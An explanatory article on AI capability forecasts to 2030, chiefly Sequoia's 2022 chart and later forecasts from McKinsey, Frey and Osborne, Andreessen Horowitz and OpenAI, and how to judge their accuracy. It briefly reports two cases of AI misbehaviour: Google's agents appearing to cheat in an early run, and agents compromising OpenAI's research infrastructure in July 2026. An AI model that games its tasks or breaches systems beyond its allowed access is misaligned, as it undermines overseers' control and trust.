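# Published timelines for AI writing, coding and image generation to 2030, and how reliable they have been

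## What a capability timeline claims

A capability timeline is a published list or chart that predicts what artificial intelligence (AI) systems will be able to do by particular years. Investors, consultancies, AI companies, surveyed researchers and forecasting groups have published them since 2022, when programs that generate text and pictures on request first reached a wide audience. The best-known example, a chart with 2030 as its last column, appeared in September 2022 in *Generative AI*, an essay by Sonya Huang and Pat Grady of the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital.

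A capability timeline is usually a grid. Each row is a medium (text, code, images, or video and games), each column is a year, and each cell holds a quality grade for how finished the output will be. A first draft gives a person something to start from, a second draft needs lighter repair, and final work is usable as it stands. Huang and Grady considered the models of 2022 useful for first drafts and prototypes, and expected the drafts to improve "until they are good enough to use as the final product". A single ability at a single date is called a milestone.

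The systems behind these rows work in two main ways. A language model produces text, including code, by repeatedly predicting a likely next fragment and adding it. Many image generators are diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove a little of it at each step, guided by the user's description, until a picture remains. Video generators have to do this for many frames and keep them consistent. *Advances in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a review for the creative industries, reports that video is significantly harder to generate than still images.

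Many newer systems are agents, which use tools to carry out a task over many steps without a person directing each one. *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes* (2025) lays out stages in which chatbots cannot use tools or memory, and the reasoning models that followed them still need a person to frame each task. *Vibe Coding* (2026) traces programming tools from the autocompletion of the 1990s to the command-line agents of 2024 and 2025, which work on all the files of a software project. Huang and Grady described most demonstrations of 2022 as "one-and-done": a person requested an output, then kept it or threw it away. Agents complicate the quality grades because they can test and redo their own drafts, so some of the repair that used to separate a first draft from final work now happens before anyone sees the result.

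### One cell, several claims

One milestone in the text row of the Sequoia chart is final drafts better than the human average by 2025. Checking it means testing at least four separate predictions.

The first is a date, and even that is imprecise. "By 2025" could mean before the year begins or before it ends, and the chart gives no probability. Huang and Grady did warn that everything from 2025 on was "just a guess".

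The cell's position among the others also predicts an order, in which text reaches the average person's level before the professional's and matures before video does. The order can be right even when every date is wrong, for instance if all the milestones arrive two years early. Dates are wrong when the forecaster misjudges the speed of progress, but an error in the order probably comes from misjudging which tasks are hard for machines, and changing the assumed speed would not correct it.

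A single quality grade also cannot fit every task in the text row, which includes writing a sentence, writing a chapter and proofreading. "Final" doesn't specify the type of text or its length. In Interconnects' *I wrote an AI textbook*, a 2026 newsletter post, an AI researcher who had just written a textbook found that models could get a sentence right but produced confusing wording, muddled organization and random conceptual errors when asked for a whole chapter. The researcher also praised GPT 5.5 Pro, since replaced by newer models, for finding deep and surprising typos in a near-final draft of the book.

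The comparison group may be the least clear part of a timeline's claim. The average adult rarely writes a polished final draft, so "better than the human average" could be a low bar. The average professional sets a higher one, and the best professionals a higher one still. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) found the same split in forecasts of human-level AI in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organization RAND. One common definition compares machines with a typical human across most professions, and another compares them with the top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

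Fortune (2025) reported on a study in which lawyers, who could use digital legal search tools, scored a median of 69% on legal research reports, while four AI tools scored between 74% and 78%. The tools therefore beat the median lawyer on one kind of document. The Sequoia milestone doesn't require AI to beat professionals, but it covers more than one kind of text. Critics faulted the study for leaving out some of the better-known legal AI products.

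Whether AI writes better than people can also depend on whether the judges are experts or ordinary readers, and on whether the model has been fine-tuned, meaning trained further on selected material. *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026) compared three language models with 28 writers who had graduate training in creative writing. The models and the writers both emulated 50 acclaimed authors, and expert and lay judges compared the results in pairs without knowing who or what had produced them. The models reached expert level after fine-tuning on high-quality books.

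The cell doesn't cover cost, reliability or human help. Its wording would fit both a system that produced one excellent essay in twenty attempts, with an editor picking the best, and one that produced an excellent essay every time for a few cents.

### Four readings of "can do"

Most arguments over whether a milestone came true go back to these gaps. "AI can do X by year Y" has at least four readings:

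- *A single demonstration.* Somebody has got a system to do X at least once, under whatever conditions.
- *A typical result.* An ordinary user who asks for X usually gets it.
- *A commercial product.* A company offers X to customers, who can use it without the help of the researchers who built it.
- *Wide adoption.* A large share of the people who need X done routinely use AI for it.

A capability claim is easiest to satisfy when it requires only a single demonstration. In August 2022, a picture made with the image generator Midjourney won an award at a Colorado art show, ahead of works by human artists. Workweek's *AI Arrives* (2022) noted that this infuriated many people. By that standard, AI could already beat artists before the Sequoia chart came out in September. But one winning picture doesn't show how many failures came before it, or what the next user would get.

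In a larger example, Google announced in May 2026 that a team of its agents had built an operating system from scratch. The run took 93 subagents and 15,314 calls to the model, and the finished system could run the video game Doom. Google put the cost at $916.92 and credited a single prompt. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues found that the prompt was many thousands of lines long and that Google had not defined what counted as human intervention. After an earlier run in which the agents appeared to cheat, Google's team had added safeguards and started again. Simple operating systems are a common student project with public code, yet Google reported no check for copying, and it did not release the prompt, the code or the logs. Rabanser and colleagues still accepted the run as further evidence that agents can work for very long periods without getting stuck. That seems fair, though the run doesn't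 show how often other users would get the same result.

To learn what is typical, researchers mostly use benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule for comparing AI systems. A benchmark score is harder to cherry-pick than a demonstration because it covers many tasks, and they are the same for every system. But Sarma and colleagues note that leading benchmarks often stop being useful within two years, as the best systems approach full marks, and that test questions leak into the data companies use to train their models.

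The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) that the tasks easiest to score are the least like professional work. OpenAI's GPT-4 reportedly scored among the top 10% of people taking the bar exam, the test for admission to legal practice, but the exam mostly rewards knowledge of the subject, which language models are good at retrieving. Preparing a legal filing takes judgement and has no answer key. They also describe a "capability-reliability gap", in which a system that succeeds most of the time may still be useless for a job where each failure has serious consequences.

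That gap is one reason why products lag behind demonstrations. In remarks printed by the technology publisher O'Reilly, Narayanan pointed out that people expect software to do the same thing every time, and that companies are still working out how to make an unreliable technology meet that expectation. For example, GamesRadar+ reported in 2026 that the gaming company Roblox had announced a new feature and a research lab experiment together. Users could already try the feature, which generates interactive 3D objects such as cars from a written prompt. The experiment turns any text or image into a playable video world. Anyone who puts "AI generates games" in a timeline would have to specify which of the two they mean.

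Adoption comes last and takes the longest to measure, because counting users can mislead. Narayanan and Kapoor cite an August 2024 survey in which 40% of American adults used generative AI, but most used it so rarely that it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

### Capability and adoption

Capability is what a system can do at its best, and adoption is how widely people use it for that purpose. The same forecast can be right if read as a claim about capability and wrong if read as a claim about adoption. Sequoia Capital's *Generative AI's Act Two*, published a year after the chart, said the firm had expected to wait nearly a decade for Hollywood-quality video and intern-level code, but now thought both had arrived. Its evidence for video was a festival of AI-made films. A festival shows demonstrations that people have selected, so it is evidence of capability, and by that measure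 the milestone was met years early. The same essay reported that the median generative AI application was opened on a given day by 14% of its monthly users, compared with 60% to 65% for some of the best consumer companies and 85% for WhatsApp. Anyone who took the forecast to mean that people would rely on these tools every day would have judged it wrong.

Readers mistake forecasts of what AI will be able to do for forecasts of how much work it will take over. The Decoder's *Sequoia Capital bets on generative AI* (2022) reprinted the chart with a caption attributing to Sequoia the view that by 2030 AI would either take over most human work in writing, programming and image-making or support it throughout. The chart grades the quality of drafts. It doesn't predict whether employers will hand the work over to a machine, which also depends on price, law, trust and habit.

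Forecasters who seem to disagree may be predicting different stages. Sarma and colleagues distinguish between when a capability first exists, when it is deployed in widely used products, and when it has measurable effects on society. Someone who expects human-level AI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 could both be right.

Researchers disagree about how long the gap lasts. Narayanan and Kapoor expect it to last decades, as it did with electricity. Factory owners got little out of electric motors until they rebuilt their factories around the production line, and the gains took nearly 40 years to show in the productivity statistics. Sarma and colleagues counter that software spreads almost at once, that ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months, and that a capable enough AI might speed up its own deployment. Narayanan and Kapoor had already answered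 part of this by arguing that people need time to change how they work, even if a free program can reach everyone in a day. The electricity comparison looks strongest for large organizations and weakest for a single person writing a draft, who has no organization to restructure.

### Dates with probabilities attached

More careful timelines replace the single year with a median forecast. This is the date by which the forecaster thinks the event is as likely to have happened as not. For a group, it is the middle member's forecast. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, which Sarma and colleagues summarize, the median forecast gave machines a 50% chance of matching or outperforming people across the board by 2047. Someone with that forecast thinks there is an even chance that the event comes later or never.

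A probability interval also shows how uncertain the forecaster is. An 80% interval from 2028 to 2050 usually means a 10% chance that the event happens before 2028 and a 10% chance that it happens after 2050 or never. Two forecasters can give the same median but very different intervals, and the one with the wider interval is less certain about the date.

An interval describes one forecaster's uncertainty, not disagreement within a group. In a 2025 survey, experts estimated the chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem, one of seven famous problems in mathematics, by 2040. One quarter of them gave an 81% chance, and another quarter gave 30%. Reporting only the middle answer would have hidden this disagreement.

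Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. If a forecaster is well calibrated, about seven in ten of the events given a 70% chance come true. Judging this takes many forecasts. A single solved problem counts in favour of the experts who said 81%, but it does not show that those who said 30% were wrong, since events with a 30% chance should happen fairly often. A grid that lists only years cannot be well or badly calibrated, because it states no probabilities. Sarma and colleagues caution that forecasters with good records earned them mostly on short-term, well-specified questions, and that this success may not carry over to events without precedent.

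A forecast can be scored only if it has a resolution criterion, a written test that decides whether it came true. Sequoia Capital's essay *2026*, published in January of that year, declared that artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most of what people can, was "here, now". It also conceded that a definition had proven elusive, so no one could have marked the forecast wrong.

Precise definitions have drawbacks too. The forecasting platform Metaculus asks when machines will reach "human-machine intelligence parity", judged by performance on exam questions in mathematics, physics and computer science. Anyone can check the result, but Narayanan and Kapoor consider the definition so watered down that the answer reveals little about AI's effects. Sarma and colleagues also think that prediction markets, which need precise criteria, probably produce earlier dates than surveys about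 human-level AI in general, because narrow targets are easier to reach than broad ones.

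## The Sequoia chart of 2022, cell by cell

Sonya Huang and Pat Grady published their essay on 19 September 2022, about ten weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Sequoia Capital credited a third author, GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI had introduced in 2020. In a postscript, Huang and Grady said GPT-3 had helped them past writer's block, suggested uses for generative AI and generated some entire sentences and paragraphs, though not the whole article. They didn't say which passages it wrote.

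### The technology they started from

Huang and Grady gave three reasons for the sudden progress. In 2017 researchers at Google had introduced the transformer, a neural network design that produced better language models and took much less time to train. Developers had then made the models far larger, and the computing power used to train them grew about a millionfold between 2015 and 2020. Finally, by 2022 the models were getting cheaper to run and easier to obtain. Until then, most developers had no access to them.

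Text started as the most advanced medium, but Huang and Grady rated the models only "decently good" at generic short or medium-length writing. For code, they reported that GitHub Copilot, which suggests code as a programmer types, generated nearly 40% of the code in projects that used it. Eleven days later, Workweek put the share at 25% in some cases. The two figures may not measure the same thing, since Workweek counted only code that reached the final project and programmers delete some of what a tool suggests.

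Image generators were newer and had spread quickly because people enjoyed sharing the results. Video and 3D generation had barely begun, and research groups were releasing their first large models as the essay came out. Huang and Grady thought AI could soon supply surface textures and painted skies for games, but that building complex scenes from a written description was "probably a long way off". Workweek was impressed by the text and image models but still called them mostly toys.

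### The cells

The columns of the chart run from before 2020 to 2030. The earliest ones look back at what models could already do, and the forecasts start with 2023. In paraphrase, the cells from 2022 onward are:

| Medium | 2022 | 2023 | 2025 | 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | Longer pieces; second drafts | Good results from tuning models for specialist fields | Final drafts better than the human average | Final drafts better than professional writers' |
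| Code | Longer passages; better accuracy | More programming languages and specialist fields | Text to product, as a draft | Text to product, as a final version better than full-time developers' |
| Images | Art, logos and photographs | Mock-ups, for example of products and buildings | Final drafts of the same kinds of design | Final drafts better than those of professional artists, designers and photographers |
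| Video, 3D and games | First attempts at models | First drafts | Second drafts | Personalized games and films |

Huang and Grady's examples of specialist writing ranged from legal contracts to screenplays. "Text to product" means that someone describes software in ordinary language and the AI produces it. Huang and Grady thought this could matter more than helping professional programmers, because it would let people who can't program make software.

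The chart has no columns for 2024 or for 2026 through 2029. A forecaster who expected AI to overtake professional writers in 2027 would have had to put that in the 2025 column, two years too early, or the 2030 column, three years too late. The 2030 column might therefore mean "in 2030" or "some time after 2025", so an error of a year or two in that column is weak evidence of how well Huang and Grady judged the speed of progress.

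The spacing of the columns also hides part of the predicted order. Text reaches second drafts in 2022 and video in 2025, so video is predicted to run three years behind text. But all four rows reach their most advanced milestone in the same column, so the chart doesn't show whether Sequoia expected AI to surpass novelists before or after it could make a film for one viewer.

The standard of comparison also changes from row to row. Text has to beat the average person and then professional writers, while code is compared only with full-time developers. Images reach final drafts in 2025 with no comparison to human work, and the video row never mentions human work. "Personalized" describes who a film is for, not how good it is, so a dull film made to one viewer's request would arguably satisfy the 2030 cell.

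The chart is more optimistic than the essay around it in two places. The text row has second drafts in 2022, but Huang and Grady wrote that people were typically using the models "for iteration or first drafts". The discrepancy is much larger for films and games. Near the end of the essay, they invited readers to "dream multiple decades out", and their examples included turning text into a Pixar film and generating rich game worlds on request. The chart has something very similar, personalized films and games, in 2030, only eight years after the essay.

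It's hard to know which date the authors believed. Perhaps the chart shows when such films and games first become possible, and the essay describes a time when they are ordinary. The authors don't draw that distinction, though, and they said these experiences "may seem like science fiction today". The earlier date was at least not eccentric. In an October 2022 article about the essay, The Decoder reported that David Holz, the head of Midjourney, expected game consoles to be able to generate entire worlds in real time within ten years.

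### How they reached the dates

Huang and Grady described no method. They introduced the chart as an illustration of how they "might expect" models to progress, and warned that the entries for 2025 and beyond, eight of the twelve forecast cells, were guesses. They came closest to stating a premise later in the essay, where they wrote that their far-fetched scenarios might become possible if progress continued at its recent rate and followed a "Large Model Moore's Law".

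Moore's Law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Engineers could plan around it because it specifies a quantity and a rate. Huang and Grady gave neither for their version. As evidence of speed, they cited the field's progress from narrow language models to automatic code completion in several years. They also didn't say that they used the law to fill in the chart.

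The Decoder set the phrase beside research by Sevilla and colleagues on the computing power used to train AI models. This doubled about every 20 months before 2010, and about every six months once modern neural networks arrived. Between 2022 and 2030, computing power would grow about 28-fold at the first rate and about 65,000-fold at the second. Huang and Grady's own figure, a millionfold increase in five years, implies a doubling every three months, which would multiply computing power about four billion times over the same eight years.

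Even if forecasters agreed on how fast computing power grows, they could not date a cell from that alone. To predict when models will write "better than professional writers", they would also have to estimate how much the writing improves with each doubling of computing power, and how good professional writers are on the same scale. Huang and Grady included a graph of models overtaking people on standard tests, such as handwriting recognition, speech recognition and reading comprehension. But most of these tests have right answers, and a model can pass all of them without producing work of professional quality.

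In January 2026, Huang and Grady made a more explicit forecast in Sequoia Capital's *2026*. It used measurements by the research organization METR of how long a task AI agents can complete, judged by the time it takes human experts. Huang and Grady put the doubling time at about seven months and thought agents could probably work reliably for about 30 minutes. At that rate, agents would reach an eight-hour day after four doublings, or 28 months. That leads to the first half of 2028, which matches their forecast of a full day's work in 2028. Readers can check this calculation, dispute the doubling time or use newer measurements, none of which is possible with their 2022 chart.

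### A forecast by an investor

Sequoia stood to gain if people believed the chart. The firm had already made several investments in generative AI, and Huang and Grady ended the essay by appealing to founders and listing their own email addresses. Workweek took the whole essay as a request for people to start AI companies. The Decoder, which listed Apple, Google and YouTube among the firm's holdings, presented generative AI as Sequoia's next big bet.

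Sequoia was looking for founders, and an investor doing that benefits from excitement. This is a reason to suspect that its dates were too early, but it isn't evidence that they were. Sequoia also had an advantage as a forecaster, because founders show venture firms their plans and prototypes before the public sees them. Huang and Grady mentioned a year later that people had pitched them ideas ranging from communities for making music to AI matchmakers.

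Sequoia's business case depended very little on the chart's later columns. It estimated that generative AI could make billions of workers at least 10% more efficient or creative, and derived "trillions of dollars of economic value" from that. It argued that people could make good use of the technology even if it couldn't write a Tolstoy novel. An investor who accepted this could have backed the same companies without believing any of the predictions for 2030.

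Sequoia loses no money when a cell in its published chart is wrong, so having its own money at stake as an investor isn't a reason to trust the chart's forecasts either. Its losses come from backing the wrong company or paying too much for the right one.

Readers still tend to treat the firm's standing as evidence. *The AGI era has arrived* (Bruce, 2026) described the January 2026 essay as a formal assessment from one of the world's most influential venture capital firms, not a random prediction by a technology blogger. Huang and Grady were more modest in the essay itself, writing that they were investors, who study markets and founders, and that they had no authority to propose a technical definition of artificial general intelligence.

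### The self-assessment of September 2023

A year after the chart, Sequoia Capital reviewed its own predictions in *Generative AI's Act Two*. Huang and Grady listed five things they had got wrong and five they had got right, mostly about business, but they didn't go through the chart cell by cell. They had not foreseen the shortage of graphics processors, for example, and had overrated the advantage a company gets from its users' data. They counted the arrival of the first hugely popular applications and the disputes over copyright among their correct predictions.

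The first error on Sequoia's list concerns dates. "Things happened quickly," Sequoia wrote. It recalled expecting to wait nearly a decade for intern-level code, Hollywood-quality video and human-sounding speech. Sequoia said that Eleven Labs' voices on TikTok and the AI film festival run by Runway, which sells video tools, made it clear that the future had arrived "at warp speed".

That recollection only partly fits the 2022 chart. Nearly a decade from September 2022 means 2030 or slightly later, and only the video forecast comes close to that. The chart puts second drafts of video in 2025 and personalized films in 2030, so a reader could reasonably take it to predict finished, Hollywood-quality video near the end of the decade.

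For code, the 2030 cell describes finished products better than those of full-time developers, which is far beyond most interns. An intern typically writes modest code that a more experienced colleague corrects. The closest match to that is probably the 2025 cell, which describes a draft product, though an intern's ordinary tasks might come earlier. On that reading, Huang and Grady expected intern-level code within about three years.

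The chart has no row for speech. Sequoia's 2022 essay said that speech applications were "just getting good" and that existing models could already produce final output for utilitarian purposes. It said the standard for films and podcasts remained high, and gave no date for when models would meet it.

Both mismatches make the original forecast look more cautious than it was, and so make the year's progress look more surprising. This needn't have been deliberate, since the authors may have been remembering the 2030 column or expectations they had never published. But an AI investor has the same interest in announcing that progress is ahead of schedule as in predicting that it will be fast, so their admission that they forecast too slow a pace is weaker evidence against bias than it might seem.

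Their evidence that the abilities had arrived is also weak. The voices and the festival have nothing to do with code. Elsewhere in the review they reported that Copilot made its users 55% more efficient, but that figure is for programmers working with a tool, and an intern-level system would have to complete a task by itself.

The convincing Eleven Labs voices showed listeners that machine speech can sound human. But people choose which clips to post, and a listener scrolling past a short video isn't comparing it carefully with a human recording. In 2022, Huang and Grady had identified film and podcasts as the hard case, particularly speech that comes out right at the first attempt, and TikTok clips don't test that. A natural voice can also improve a video without showing that a machine can produce the pictures.

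The film festival is more relevant. On the loosest reading of "can do", a single good film would show that AI could produce work of Hollywood quality. But Huang and Grady didn't compare the festival's films with Hollywood's, report what judges or audiences thought of them, or say how much of each film people had made. Runway's products at the time were tools for editing and directing, and Huang and Grady described its new Director's Mode as a way of giving users camera-like control. If a filmmaker generates many short clips, discards most of them and edits the rest into a story, the finished film shows what that person can do with the software, and the clips may still be first drafts in the chart's terms.

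The chart forecast first drafts for video in 2023. The festival is consistent with the chart's dates being either far too late or on schedule, and telling which would have required a record of how much human repair the clips needed. The festival is also a long way from the 2030 cell, in which a viewer asks for a film and gets one made to order.

The claim soon spread without these qualifications. Marketing AI Institute's *Sequoia Capital Says Generative AI Is Growing Up* said that AI could now generate text, code, audio and visuals at levels Sequoia had expected to be years away. Huang and Grady's item on speed had not mentioned text, and the chart had placed AI-written second drafts a year earlier.

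## Timelines from other investors, consultancies and AI companies

Other organizations have also based their AI timelines on judgement, and some explained their methods. In June 2023 the management consultancy McKinsey published expert estimates alongside a set from 2017. Comparing the two sets shows which expectations changed after ChatGPT and its rivals appeared.

### McKinsey's dates for human-level abilities

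One exhibit in McKinsey's *The economic potential of generative AI* estimates when technology will match the median person, and when it will match the top quarter of people, in abilities such as creativity, logical reasoning and understanding language. The comparison covers tasks that businesses need from workers, so "creativity" presumably means the kind a job requires.

McKinsey's *What's the future of generative AI?*, a later collection of charts, gives approximate years for the median standard:

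| Ability | 2017 estimate | 2023 estimate | Years earlier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding natural language | 2055 | 2025 | 30 |
| Creativity | 2048 | 2023 | 25 |
| Logical reasoning and problem solving | 2043 | 2023 | 20 |
| Social and emotional reasoning | 2050 | 2033 | 17 |
| Social and emotional output | 2048 | 2031 | 17 |
| Coordination with multiple agents | 2045 | 2035 | 10 |
| Social and emotional sensing | 2037 | 2030 | 7 |
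| Generating novel patterns and categories | 2023 | 2020 | 3 |

Three other abilities, including generating language, kept their 2017 dates.

The order changed as well as the dates. Of these eight abilities, understanding language moved from last to fourth, and coordination moved from fourth to last. If the newer estimates are right, the experts of 2017 misjudged both the speed of progress and which abilities are hard for machines.

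McKinsey expected technology to compete with the top quarter of human performers in every ability before 2040, in some cases 40 years sooner than experts had thought. A commentator in Deseret News said the estimates had moved 20 to 25 years earlier for creativity, language and some social abilities.

The size of a revision depends heavily on which estimate one quotes. For understanding language, the table shows a move of 30 years. McKinsey's June report described the same ability at the same standard, but gave the earliest year in which technology might reach it, which moved only four years, from 2027 to 2023. The 2017 estimates probably covered a very wide range, and the late end moved much further than the early end. Some of the 2017 experts may therefore have been less surprised by ChatGPT than the table suggests.

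McKinsey fed the capability dates into a model of more than 2,100 work activities in about 850 occupations. It then added time for companies to build products, for those products to become cheaper than human labor, and for their use to spread. In 2017, McKinsey estimated that half of working time would be automated between 2035 and 2070, with a midpoint around 2053. The new range was 2030 to 2060, with a midpoint of 2045. The midpoint moved by eight years, although the dates for several capabilities had moved by 20 years or more.

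McKinsey also found that its early and late scenarios for what technology could do had moved closer together, and took this as a sign of greater confidence. But it had just moved several dates by decades, and a surprise that large would normally give experts a reason to widen their ranges.

Few of the 2023 dates can be checked yet. Three of the eight in the table fall in or before the year of publication, so they are claims about the present. Only one other, understanding language by about 2025, came due by December 2026, and it looks right. *Agents, robots, and us*, a McKinsey report (Yee, Madgavkar and colleagues, November 2025), noted that AI models could match people in school and university exams across several subjects, though exams are a lenient test of understanding language.

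Some of the later dates look more accurate than others so far. Yee and colleagues still considered social and emotional skills mostly beyond AI's abilities, which fits dates of 2030 to 2033. The 2035 date for coordination may prove much too late, given that Google had 93 agents building an operating system together in May 2026. But McKinsey's label could cover either dividing a program among copies of a model or coordinating people in a workplace, which are different tasks.

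McKinsey's 2023 and 2025 headline figures are also not directly comparable, so the lower 2025 figure is not evidence that it lowered its forecast. In 2023 it estimated that existing technology could in theory automate activities that take up 60% to 70% of working time. By 2025 the estimate was 57%, but that figure covers only the United States and comes from the experts' late scenario. The early scenario still gave 60% to 70% of hours worldwide.

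### Frey and Osborne on creative work

McKinsey's experts estimated that AI would reach median human creativity in about 2023. That same year, the Oxford researchers Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne argued that AI still lacked creativity in an important sense. They were known for a 2013 paper estimating that 47% of jobs were exposed to advances in machine learning and robotics. Their forecast for creative work was mainly about the order in which jobs would be automated. Barring major unforeseen leaps, they expected tasks that need creativity, social intelligence or manual work in unpredictable surroundings to remain safe. They rated journalists, scientists, software engineers, art directors and architects as low-risk, and telemarketers and fashion models as high-risk.

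In *Generative AI and the Future of Work*, Frey and Osborne (2023) asked whether they had underestimated how much machines could soon do. They partly conceded this for social tasks, and now expected many jobs without face-to-face contact, such as travel agents and call center operators, to disappear. They expected people to keep handling long-term relationships that benefit from meeting in person.

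Frey and Osborne defended most of their old view on creativity, but on narrower grounds. They argued that generative AI recombines existing work, so no amount of data on impressionist painting would have led to Marcel Duchamp's *Fountain*, a urinal he bought from a plumbing supplier and displayed as sculpture. In their view, AI does best when it has a known goal to optimize, and someone trying to make an entirely new kind of thing can't specify one. It is unclear, for example, what Duchamp could have typed into a prompt. They also cited a crowdsourcing experiment in which AI's solutions had potentially high financial value but were generally less novel than people's.

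This defence changes the standard to inventing a new art form, which art directors and journalists rarely do. Frey and Osborne also accepted that new combinations of old styles could be worth a lot of money in music, film and interior design. Their 2013 forecast therefore looks wrong for much of the creative work that people are paid to do, even if it still holds for rare breakthroughs. McKinsey's date can be right at the same time, because the median worker doesn't make such breakthroughs.

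Their forecast about the technology itself was worse. They suggested that language models might not get much better than those of 2023. Training data was running short, and GPT-4 had cost more than $100 million to train, so they doubted that many companies would keep investing on that scale. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), by September 2026 the company had a system that could do research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

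### Artists before programmers

*Art Isn't Dead, It's Just Machine-Generated* (Appenzeller, Bornstein and colleagues, November 2022), from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, predicted that AI would replace artists long before it replaced programmers. Frey and Osborne had listed both jobs as safe. Sequoia's chart, published two months before the Andreessen Horowitz article, showed AI overtaking both professional artists and professional programmers in its 2030 column.

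They reasoned that a program with a small mistake may fail or let an attacker in, whereas a picture usually has no strict standard of correctness. They cited a study in which 40% of AI-generated code contained vulnerabilities, in scenarios that matched known high-risk weaknesses. Somebody therefore has to check the code, which they thought took nearly as much effort as writing it. If so, checking limits how much labor AI can save, however fast it writes. They put the productivity gain from tools like Copilot at about twofold or less. By some estimates, programmers had gained two- to fivefold from the earlier move from assembly language to C.

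A user can check a picture at a glance, and can enter a prompt and choose from a dozen results in under a minute. Guido Appenzeller retrained an image model on a few dozen photographs of himself for about 50 cents, after which each new picture cost about a tenth of a cent. Even if a person could make a custom photorealistic image in an hour for $10, the model would be about 10,000 times cheaper.

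They also made an argument about originality that is almost the opposite of Frey and Osborne's. They wrote that recombining earlier work may be enough for most commercial art, since the music and film industries have always sold imitations of their own hits, but that the value of a software system often lies in details and trade-offs that no earlier system contains.

The premise about correctness was sound, but I would not have followed them from it to slow progress in code.

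Code has an advantage they left out, because a computer can do much of the checking. An agent can use error messages to work out what to repair, but no comparable test shows whether an illustration suits a magazine. Frey and Osborne's remark about known goals applies here because software tests supply such a goal, so the strictness that was supposed to protect programmers also gave AI developers a target.

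Frey and Osborne's version of the argument from error depended on whether a mistake can be undone. People can edit or delete a bad text, but they can't reverse a fatal car crash. By that test, much programming is low-risk, because developers can find and fix many faults before anyone uses the software.

Later evidence supports the order better than the phrase "long before". Image models were producing cheap, usable pictures in 2022. In 2025, Yee and colleagues listed coding among the skills that automation could disrupt most by 2030. Programmers still supervise the work, though. At OpenAI, in the six months before September 2026, agents needed at least one human intervention in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks they completed successfully. "Replace" also refers to jobs, and neither the price of a picture nor an agent's success rate can show whether AI has replaced workers.

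### Altman's sequence for 2025 to 2027

AI companies forecast their own products. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, wrote in the June 2025 essay *The Gentle Singularity* that agents that do real cognitive work had already arrived in 2025, that systems that arrive at new insights would likely follow in 2026, and that robots that do tasks in the physical world might arrive in 2027.

The agents did exist in 2025, but few people relied on them. Even at OpenAI, the median researcher made only modest use of coding agents at the start of 2026, according to the company. The 2026 milestone was a fairly safe forecast, because one new result from any system in any field would arguably meet it.

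The robots aren't due until 2027, but read literally, that milestone was met long ago, since factory robots have done physical tasks for decades. If Altman meant general-purpose machines, there was a long way to go. Yee and colleagues reported in late 2025 that most humanoid robots could run for only two to four hours per charge. Advanced, safe models cost $150,000 to $500,000, and the price would have to fall to roughly $20,000 to $50,000 for large-scale use.

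### OpenAI's research intern

OpenAI gave its most precise public dates in an October 2025 livestream. Altman set a goal of building an automated AI research intern by September 2026 and a "true automated AI researcher" by March 2028, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Sets 2026 Goal for AI Research Intern, Plans $1.4T Compute Push*. He added, "We may totally fail at this goal." The Information attributed the same dates to OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, but as something the company expected rather than a goal. Neither the goal nor the expectation came with a probability.

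On 6 September 2026, OpenAI said it had reached the first goal "according to our measurements". It defined a research intern as a system that completes clearly specified research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

The most widely quoted evidence was that by mid-August OpenAI's research organization used 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. Before June, agents' total running time had been lower than total human working time. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, overstated the result by describing it as more than three days of research output per human day. The figure measures how long agents run, so eight hours spent on a failed experiment count as much as eight hours spent on a successful one. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* interpreted it more carefully, as the amount of work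 that OpenAI hands to agents.

Spending figures have the same limitation. The median researcher used more than $600 of computing a day at OpenAI's public prices, and the researcher at the 90th percentile more than $7,000. The number of experiments per active experimenter reached its highest level since tracking began in January 2025, but OpenAI acknowledged that its computing power had also grown significantly.

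Success rates are a closer measure of the goal. OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether agents had completed the tasks researchers gave them. Success generally rose between January and July at several levels of difficulty. The analysis left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain, which could overstate the agents' success if unclear results are more often failures. OpenAI's figure for human interventions covered tasks of up to eight hours, while its definition extends to a few days. Very little of what the agents produced was high-level planning.

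None of this refutes the declaration, because human interns also need help with a day's work, and someone else usually chooses what they work on. OpenAI probably met the goal on time by its own definition. The October version was more demanding in one respect, because Altman had spoken of running the system on hundreds of thousands of graphics processors, which the September definition doesn't require.

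### What a company's target is worth as a forecast

Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an ‘Automated Research Intern’* (2026) pointed out that OpenAI had set the goal, defined it, measured the results and published the assessment. OpenAI could also assign people and computers to its target, whereas McKinsey's experts could do nothing to make machines more creative by a given year.

That control is an advantage for a reader who only wants to know what will happen. Someone who trusted the September 2026 date would have been right, at least on OpenAI's terms, whether the company foresaw the result or forced it. Companies can also see their unreleased models, which outsiders can't. But meeting a target this way is weak evidence that a company understands the general pace of AI, so it gives little reason to trust the company's dates for things it doesn't control, such as how quickly other businesses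 adopt its products.

A company that controls its own schedule can also miss a date on purpose. In July 2026, after finding that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI temporarily shut down a service it used for training and paused some training of its latest models for two weeks. It has promised to slow or stop development if it finds a safety risk unacceptable. Kahn reported that Pachocki expects and hopes that voluntary slowdowns will become common. The chance of an automated researcher by March 2028 therefore depends partly on whether OpenAI, or a government, decides against building it on schedule.

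OpenAI's freedom to define success is harder to allow for. The same system would have failed if OpenAI had required an intern who works for a week without help. One success is also weak evidence about a company's record unless its other public targets are counted, including any it stopped mentioning. Altman announced his goals alongside a plan for $1.4 trillion of computing, and a company raising money on that scale has a reason to announce ambitious dates and to conclude that it has met them.

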